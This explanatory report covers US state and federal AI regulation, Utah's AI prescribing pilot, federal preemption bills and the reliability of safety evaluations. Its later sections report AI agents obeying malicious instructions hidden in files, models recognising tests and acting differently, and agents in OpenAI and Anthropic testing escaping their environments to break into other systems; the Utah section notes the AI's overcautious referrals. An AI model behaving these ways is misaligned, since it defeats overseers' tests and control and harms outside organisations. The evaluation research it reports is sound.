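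Colorado's new law drops the risk-management programmes and impact assessments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), companies must instead tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then correct false data and ask for a review by a human who has the power to change the decision and doesn't simply defer to the software. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such software and that individuals can't sue under it.

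Colorado replaced its first AI law before any company had to obey it, so nobody found out whether impact assessments reduced discrimination or how much they cost. Legislators were responding to predictions rather than to results. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, from another law firm, reports that many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. Like the warnings about leaving the EU, these are better evidence of what companies wanted than of what they would have done.

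Preparing for a law can reveal defects before anyone has to comply. A company's lawyers may find that they cannot tell which software a definition covers, and legislators can then fix it. In Colorado, two years of negotiation also produced a text that nearly every legislator would support. The state learned something about the law's burden and political prospects, but nothing about its effect on discrimination.

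The revision also removed the first law's impact assessments and required notices to the attorney general, which could have shown officials patterns across many decisions. Each of the new explanations goes to a single rejected applicant, although companies must keep compliance records for three years.

Colorado's law influenced other states before it had produced any results. Curl and Rozenshtein report that Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, which the governor vetoed, while Illinois and California adopted rules on discrimination by hiring software. From January 2027, Colorado, Illinois and California will have different rules for such software. Researchers could compare their effects if someone collects rejection rates in the same form in each state.

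### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has come closest to a planned experiment. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, if the agency that enforces the rule approves, and can extend the agreement twice. Officials say in the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* that they make these agreements mainly to gather evidence about whether the rule should change.

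The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. It began in January 2026 and covers about 190 common drugs but no controlled substances. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan. Physicians would review the AI's output before renewals were issued for the first 250 patients, and after they were issued for the next 1,000. From then on, they would check only a sample.

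The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report each month how many renewals the AI accepts and refuses, and how often physicians agree with it. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. It can't move to the next stage if it misses a benchmark.

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28 per cent to a physician, who considered the referral appropriate 69 per cent of the time and overcautious the rest. Physicians therefore agreed with the AI in about 85 per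 cent of all cases. Most disagreements were about excessive caution or a need for more information.

The results warrant caution. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has begun an independent review. The pilot also has no comparison group. Ordinary doctors make mistakes when they renew prescriptions, and late renewals harm patients, so the 91 per cent figure can't show whether the AI makes patients safer than the usual system does.

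About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but said the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A small trial can miss rare errors. If reviewers see no serious error in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2 per cent, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. After 1,250 cases without one, it could still be 0.24 per cent, or about one renewal in 420.

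Utah later tightened the requirement for moving to the second stage. Doctronic had needed 250 filled prescriptions in total, so a rarely used drug could have advanced without a single reviewed case. Now it needs 250 for each group of drugs. The office also removed the sedative butalbital and the heart drug flecainide from the list. A state can make corrections like these while a physician still checks every renewal.

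The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and it called for the pilot's suspension. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewals often need individual judgement, for example when a patient has new side effects or an overdue blood test. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

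Utah has also authorised an AI from Nolla Health to diagnose mild acne and treat it with pre-approved topical medicines. Starting a new treatment carries more responsibility than renewing an old one, so the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it scrutinises such pilots more closely. Its clinical pilots usually begin with clinicians reviewing the AI's decisions in advance and move to lighter monitoring only after the AI reaches a set rate of agreement with them.

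Other states can learn from these pilots more easily than from most laws, because Utah publishes the agreements and some of the data. State law also requires a yearly report to legislators on findings and recommended legislation, according to FindLaw's *Creation of Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Doctronic says it has spoken to regulators in Arizona. However, it chose Utah partly because it admired the state's programme, and a company that wants close supervision may be more careful than one required to accept it.

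Utah's officials say they are less willing to run tests when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo. Their method suits errors that are frequent enough to count and mild enough to correct, but not the worst risks from frontier models.

### What researchers have measured

Research on state AI policy has mostly examined what governments write. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports from 18 state AI committees, coding the benefits and risks each report described for different parts of the economy and scoring how deeply it discussed them. The reports gave more weight to benefits and tended to treat risks briefly and vaguely. The paper also cites a finding by Parinandi and colleagues that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. This doesn't show that the committees caused the laws, since a state already worried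 about AI might both set up a committee and pass such laws.

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) examines citations in states' guidance for schools to see whether states learn from one another or rely on the same outside sources. It draws on earlier research that found states often imitate peers they regard as legitimate and take standards from outside organisations. States that copy for those reasons may not check whether the policy worked where it was first adopted.

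*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes separate work that compares bills to find reused language. Its own tool scores policy texts on five subjects, including safety and security. A safety score shows how much attention a law gives to safety, but a law that discusses safety at length may still prevent no accidents.

None of these studies measures whether a state AI law made anyone safer, and no published study appears to have done so. The states have produced many different AI laws, but so far there is very little evidence about their effects.

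### Convergence, resilience and catastrophic risk

Zhang makes the best-known case for leaving AI regulation to the states, in an essay that the Dhaka Courier reprinted. She argues that companies tend to follow the strictest workable rule everywhere, as carmakers did with California's emissions limits, so 50 legislatures will not produce 50 separate sets of practices. She also argues that states can try different rules and discard the ones that fail. She contrasts this with China, where central control let officials act fast but also led to large mistakes, as in the pandemic and the crackdown on internet companies.

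The frontier laws support Zhang's prediction of convergence, but they don't clearly show convergence on the strictest rule. New York weakened its bill to match California's. Newsom had already vetoed a much stricter California bill, a decision Zhang attributes partly to competition between states for investment. Illinois's audit requirement, however, may raise standards everywhere if developers use one safety plan for the whole country.

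Convergence also weakens some of the resilience she expects, since states that copy a rule share its mistakes. But states also provide resilience that doesn't depend on having different rules, because no single election could undo all their laws at once. When President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, the states could still legislate, and three went on to pass frontier laws.

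One objection to state experiments is that they affect people who never voted for them. In his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that California and New York have so much influence on national markets that they could dictate AI policy for everyone. Brandeis's argument depended on the consequences of an experiment staying within the state that tried it, and Thierer is right that the costs of a large state's AI rules often spread to other states.

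Catastrophic risks are a more serious problem for the laboratory argument. States can watch for harmful advice from chatbots and tighten the rules when they find it, but they can't responsibly wait for a model to help cause an epidemic before deciding which testing rule was too weak. Bommasani and colleagues warn that some AI harms could be irreversible, and argue that policymakers should use predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as well as observed harm.

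States could still run useful experiments by comparing ways of detecting danger instead of counting disasters. Illinois, for example, could learn whether independent auditors notice when a developer skips a test for weapons risks that it had promised to run. The state would have a measurable result before anyone was hurt, and other states could adopt the audits if they worked. Although adding such a check may impose costs on companies and customers in other states, removing a check on a frontier model could expose people in every state to a catastrophe.

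## The US dispute over replacing state AI laws with one federal law

Congress could end the states' experiments at any time, because federal law can displace state law. Since 2025 its members have proposed several ways to do this. The proposals differ in uniformity (whether one rule applies in every state) and stringency (how much the rule requires). A law can have one without the other. For example, if Congress banned state AI rules without replacing them, the result would be uniform but would require nothing of developers.

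### The ten-year moratorium

The first major proposal was a clause in a large budget bill that the House of Representatives passed by one vote on 22 May 2025. For ten years, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, and state laws meant to make AI easier to deploy. States could still have differed from one another, but mostly by being more permissive.

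The clause created no federal safety duty. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) says in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Haykel (2025) says the state laws at risk included those on children's online safety, consumer protection, governments' own use of AI and developers' duties.

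Supporters of the moratorium often cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, replied that the tax law covered one well-defined activity, while the moratorium covered almost everything states might do about AI.

Some supporters of the moratorium wanted to give Congress time to write a better law. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had signed his own state's AI law a year earlier, but a spokesman said Polis backed a moratorium so that Congress could create "a true 50-state solution", according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the moratorium could freeze regulation for a decade because Congress reacts more slowly than the states to new technology.

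In June 2025, 260 state legislators from both parties and all 50 states asked Congress to drop the clause. Senators tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money, then by shortening it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the clause's opponents. Some of the 99 senators wanted a federal law first, and others were mainly worried about children or states' rights, so the vote doesn't show that all of them preferred different rules in different states.

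### The executive order of December 2025

Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funds from the states that had them. It also called for a federal bill to preempt state laws that conflicted with the administration's AI policy. According to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the White House followed with a draft framework for such a bill in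 March 2026.

The order imposed no safety duties on developers and set no end date for the pressure. It also didn't stop New York and Illinois from adopting their frontier AI laws.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill for discussion. Obernolte had supported the moratorium, while Trahan had favoured more oversight of AI. Bullock reports that Trahan agreed to the bill after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability.

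The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states from having any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development covers everything a developer does before release, including training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough. States could still regulate what happens after release and apply their general laws, and people could still sue for damages. The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

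In return, the draft would create federal duties for developers of frontier models. Trahan's office described the main ones in an FAQ. Large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. They would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plan was good enough. The draft would raise the yearly budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation from $15 million to $100 million. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million a day.

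Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and preempt only a few others. Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between laws it federalizes and laws it preempts. Some of the laws it would displace have no federal equivalent. For example, California requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data, but the draft would require transparency only from frontier developers. Voluntary standards would also replace part of a California law on labelling AI-generated images.

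Bullock thinks the ban would cover more than its sponsors said, because courts look at what a law does as well as how it is worded. He cites a California law against selling certain meat, which the US Supreme Court struck down because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, something only the federal government could do. Similarly, a state might bar companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. If a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the state was regulating development.

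Bullock also expects the draft to preempt Colorado's new law on automated decisions and a Texas law against building certain harmful systems. He calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because of the preemption. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), groups representing industry, labour and civil society all opposed the draft.

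### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 the same sponsors and four colleagues introduced a separate, narrower House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925), based on the draft's safety provisions. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and set rules for their own agencies.

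The bill doesn't define a "new" obligation. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The clause doesn't mention whistleblowers, so California's and Illinois's protections for them would probably survive. It also doesn't mention state laws that directly forbid releasing a dangerous model, although a company could argue in court that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme.

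The federal duties increase with a developer's size:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| One that also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety plan and pay for a yearly independent audit |
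| One with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model, or its release, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals if the danger continued. None of the three state frontier laws provides such a power. The federal government also lacked one on 12 June, when it used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock argues that the episode shows why Congress should set out a procedure in advance.

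Two features of the bill could make its rules hard to correct. The preemption clause has no end date, so the narrower ban would also be permanent unless Congress repealed it. Federal officials could raise the computation threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the duties to smaller models. States might not be able to fill the gap, since the clause on incident reports applies to any AI model, not just frontier ones.

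The test for safeguards could also be weak. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A developer could therefore justify a considerable risk by predicting enormous benefits, such as cures for common diseases.

### Proposals from the Senate and from Anthropic

In September 2026 Reuters reported that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026) summarises the terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

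The FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies only when danger is imminent, so a general power to block unsafe models could be stricter. But the senators had not published any text by mid-September, and how much power the government would have was still under discussion.

| Proposal | What states could no longer do | Federal safety duty in its place | When preemption would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (May 2025) | Enforce most laws aimed at AI | None | After ten years |
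| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Regulate how developers build and test models before release | Safety plans, incident reports, audits and licensed assessors | After three years, unless renewed |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Add duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar duties that depend on size, plus emergency orders | No end date |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Not settled publicly | A duty to design against catastrophes, and a power to block models | Not settled publicly |

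In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act first and defend the order later. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

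### After the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in the 3 November 2026 elections. Rijo (2026) writes in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act had not left committee by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Like every other pending bill, it will lapse when the outgoing Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

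Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill with narrower preemption in early 2027. The day after the election, he thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require.

However, Trump can still veto a bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which on Hashim's figures would require 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will push Congress towards lighter rules. Even a Congress that wants a strict national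 law may therefore have to choose between a weaker one and leaving regulation to the states.

### Is three years too long?

Although three years is a short time for Congress, AI can change a lot in that period. Bullock thinks AI could have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two. He worries more about the state laws that the June draft would prevent from 2027 to 2029, when the dangers may be clearer, than about the ones it would cancel. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports similar fears among state leaders, who want to be able to respond to AI's worst effects.

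Trahan's office presents the end date as a safeguard because it would force Congress to revisit the subject. But a temporary ban can last much longer than planned. The Internet Tax Freedom Act began with a three-year ban, which Congress kept extending and made permanent in 2016. A future Congress might renew a ban on state AI laws as easily, especially if companies had grown used to it.

The risk also depends on whether federal officials can improve the rules in the meantime. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for safety plans and update key definitions without waiting for Congress. The ten-year moratorium included no federal rules to update. Three years without new state laws would do less harm if the department used these powers, but Bullock doubts that the current Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, would make the work a priority.

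Preemption would also come early in the states' experiments. Callander and Harstad argue for harmonizing after a period of experimentation, on the assumption that governments can see which policies worked, but no state yet has evidence that its frontier AI law prevented harm. If Congress passed a law now, it would be choosing between the states' approaches without knowing how they had performed. However, waiting could be worse if a serious accident happened before Congress acted.

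### Do inconsistent duties make compliance harder?

Thierer told Congress in September 2025 that dozens of different definitions of terms such as "high risk" AI would discourage development, and that small companies would struggle most. Some Democratic governors had similar worries. He quoted New York's Kathy Hochul as saying that separate state rules were not "a model for inspiring innovation". Hochul signed New York's own frontier AI law three months after Thierer's testimony.

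State laws can differ without conflicting. New York and California set different deadlines for reporting an accident, but a developer can obey both laws by meeting the shorter one, though this takes some extra paperwork. The problem would be much worse if one state required a developer to publish a test result that another required it to keep secret.

CSIS found an emerging consensus on safety plans, including in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts, so the case against inconsistent rules is weakest for frontier safety. It is stronger for software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, where Colorado, Illinois and California are adopting different duties. The FRONTIER Act would displace the states' frontier laws but leave them free to regulate employers and lenders that use such software. Most of the differences between state laws would therefore remain, although the act's sponsors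 present it as the end of a "fifty-state patchwork", a phrase one of them uses in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026).

A better reason to replace the state frontier laws is that federal officials could oversee AI companies more effectively. Thierer notes that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that bear on AI safety. Bullock, who wants stricter oversight than Thierer, makes a related argument about auditors. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives state officials no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Auditors may then compete for business by asking fewer questions. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and withdraw the licences of auditors that did poor work.

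California's law has a similar weakness. Bullock says xAI complies by publishing a cursory and general safety plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Federal officials could set a minimum standard for these plans, as both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act propose.

### The same strategy for opposite ends

Bullock and Thierer both want Congress to take over frontier safety. Bullock wants federal officials to demand more of developers than the states can, while Thierer wants to prevent what he calls "European-style" regulation. Thierer would preempt state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments as well as state frontier laws.

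People also defend state freedom for opposite reasons. ARI and EFF want states to be able to adopt stronger protections when Congress does not. Thierer wants Congress to preempt many state laws, but he also suggests that states create sandboxes and pass "right to compute" laws like Montana's, which protects people's access to computing power. He cites an older argument by the law professor Dan Burk that when online companies follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, no other state can try a lighter one. On that view, a federal law that removed the strictest rules would give permissive states more freedom to experiment.

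A simple example shows how uniformity and stringency affect safety separately. Suppose state X requires safety work worth 5 on some scale, and state Y requires nothing. A frontier developer sells one model nationwide, so it follows X's rule in both states. A company that makes recruitment software can sell a different version in each. If we ignore safety work that companies do voluntarily, people get the following protection:

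| Law | Frontier model, both states | Recruitment tool in X | Recruitment tool in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Federal law worth 7 replaces them | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Federal law worth 3 replaces them | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ban on state laws, with no federal rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Federal minimum floor of 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The strong federal law protects everyone better, and the ban protects nobody. The weak federal law helps job applicants in Y, who had no protection, but harms those in X. For frontier models, it makes everyone less safe, because X's rule already protected people in Y too. A federal law on frontier models therefore reduces safety unless it is as protective as the strictest state's law, but a weak federal law on recruitment tools could still help more people than it harms.

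Brad Carson, ARI's president, raised this danger when he told Roll Call that the June draft "takes the current floor" and makes it a federal ceiling. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had already argued against making California's frontier law the national rule, because a company could comply by publishing a plan to do almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and could drop a promise by publishing a new plan. If Congress copied that law and preempted the other state laws, developers would face a single rule, but Illinois would lose its required audits.

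The FRONTIER Act is stronger than that, since it includes audits and lets federal officials set minimum requirements for safety plans. Bullock would accept Congress replacing state laws with stronger federal ones if it displaced only those on catastrophic risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The moratorium fails that test entirely, and the June draft fails it wherever it would remove a state duty without replacing it. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to passing, but Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, so the officials who would write the detailed rules might make them lenient.

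Trahan's office offered a partial answer to the problem of a reluctant regulator. The June draft would let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, so that Washington would not be "a single point of failure". The FRONTIER Act keeps state enforcement, but if the US Attorney General sues a developer for breaking the rules on licensed assessments, states can't start their own cases over the same violations, and courts must pause any already begun. A state can still act when federal officials do nothing, but it can't take over a case they are pursuing half-heartedly.

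## How reliable today's AI safety tests are as a basis for a common standard

The FRONTIER Act would have auditors and licensed organisations judge whether a frontier model's safeguards are good enough, which would require tests. A national or international standard would spread good practice if those tests are sound, but if they are poor, it would spread the same mistake and keep it in place, because common rules are hard to change. Government institutes have found that their own test results vary enough to change a verdict.

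### What a pre-release evaluation does

In a pre-release evaluation, a developer gives testers access to a model before the public can use it. The testers set it tasks related to a particular danger, such as finding flaws in software, and score the results. Some tests measure what the model can do, and others measure whether it refuses. According to NIST, the US standards agency, American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. They had access for a limited period, ran separate but complementary tests, and gave OpenAI their findings before the release.

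A safety test's result depends on the conditions the testers choose. A model may answer better if the prompt tells it to reason step by step, and it can solve more problems with tools for running code. Its safeguards may work in English but fail in Telugu.

Test results also depend on how many times the tester tries. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 30 per cent of attempts. A laboratory that tries once will probably report that the model can't do it. A laboratory that tries ten times has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Both would accurately report what they saw, but the second result is a better guide to the danger because attackers can usually try more than once. A developer that wants a reassuring report therefore has a reason to test only once.

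### The joint testing exercises

An international network of government AI institutes was founded in November 2024. Its ten members include the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, and groups of them have run three joint exercises to compare methods.

| Exercise | Who led it | What they tested | Where results differed | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One model's maths, reading and language skills | Scores for the same model on the same test | Corrected software and discussed agreeing on methods in advance |
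| Reported February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Safeguards in ten languages, and hacking skills | Automated graders and human reviewers | Agreed on prompts for the hacking tests beforehand |
| Reported January 2026 | Singapore, United Kingdom | AI agents' handling of fraud, private data and hacking tasks | Automated judges and human reviewers | Used two automated judges and rewrote their instructions |

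In the first exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) gave primary-school maths problems to Meta's openly released model, Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore's institute initially scored the model at 89.9 per cent, while the British and American institutes' final scores were 94.8 and 96.4. The three compared their code and transcripts and found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and cut off its reasoning at different lengths. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

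This supports both common methods and separate testers. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original software, they would have agreed on the wrong score and had little reason to look for a fault.

A reading test produced a wider gap that wasn't due to a software error. The test included unanswerable questions to see whether the model would make up an answer. The American institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore's at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. If a law had set a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries.

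The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) covers the second exercise. Automated grading made the results look fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found grading errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also found that people could disagree about how to judge an answer even within a single language, and asked for more detailed grading criteria.

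### What the test of AI agents found

The third exercise was the largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from eight countries and the European Commission. For the tests on fraud and private data, two models acting as agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or handled an ambiguous task safely, for example by asking for clarification.

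The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. These scores are a poor guide to today's frontier models, and the institutes were mainly interested in the methods. With 156 tasks, a score of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way from chance alone, so a difference of several points between two laboratories may not be real.

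Grading added more uncertainty, because people and automated judges often disagreed about whether an agent had passed. Depending on the language, they disagreed in 15 to 36 per cent of cases for one judge model and 23 to 41 per cent for the other. The automated judges were usually too lenient. In one task, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. If every country relied on the same judge model, all their tests would share its leniency.

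A model can also score well on a safety test because it is incompetent. Canada's institute found that when a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, both models did better in Farsi than in English. It concluded that they were probably worse at following the instruction in Farsi, not more careful, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. With a pass mark based on today's scores, regulators could therefore approve the next version of a model even though it had lost this accidental protection.

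For the hacking tests, testers gave two other models 119 tasks and ten attempts at each. The choice of test set had the largest effect on the results, while changing the prompts or removing a tool had no significant effect. The prompt finding seems to conflict with the first exercise, where the institute that refined its prompts most got the highest reading score. But the testers tried only two alternative prompts on two models, so the finding doesn't show that prompts are unimportant. It does suggest that the test conditions a standard needs to specify are hard to know in advance.

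Faults in the tests made the models look less capable. On the easier test set, 40 per cent of one model's failures and 13 per cent of the other's showed signs of technical problems, such as missing files. One task misnamed a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Stronger models might have worked around these problems, but a regulator could still mistake failures caused by a broken test for evidence that a model is safe.

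The network has since changed its name and refocused on the science behind evaluation, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute. NIST (2026) reports that participants at a December 2025 meeting reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing. NIST also published draft best practices for comment. The agreement so far covers how to run and report tests, but not which score makes a model safe.

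### Models that recognize a test

A test is a poor guide if the product behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, recognised official laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers noticed the difference in 2014 when they measured emissions on the road. Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognise tests, but an AI model can learn to do so without anyone intending it.

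*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Also in 2025, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found that awareness of being tested made models less likely to deceive. Models' test scores could therefore overstate how honest they would be in ordinary use.

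Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. Some agents carried out a harmful task while warning against doing it in the real world. They might have refused outside the test, but nobody checked. These few cases can't show how common the problem is.

Using a fixed set of questions makes a safety test less reliable, because the questions may end up in developers' training data. Changing the questions regularly would help, as would checking how models behave in ordinary use. Separate testers in different countries might also notice a model that behaves well only on one country's test.

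### Thresholds of training computation

Several laws already share one technical measure, training computation. Engineers estimate the number of operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ used in California, New York and South Korea.

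A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and a regulator can check it against company records without deciding how to test for danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using it as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely.

But the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. In 2024, researchers, some of them from Epoch AI, estimated that it had been halving about every eight months for language models. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below both thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, reportedly beat leading American models on several benchmarks, but the same formula puts its training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

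An outdated threshold does less harm if officials can correct it. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and can apply the strictest duties to a model below it. California's officials can only recommend that the legislature change the state's threshold. Governments could also set their own thresholds but agree on how to count operations, including those used to adapt a model after initial training.

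### The AI Act's exemption for research

The AI Act also makes a broader assumption, that a model can do little harm before release. Apollo Research quotes the provision that excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. *Recital 25* explains this exclusion on the grounds that the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

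That assumption has looked weaker since agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

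Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission now plans formal investigations, which could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

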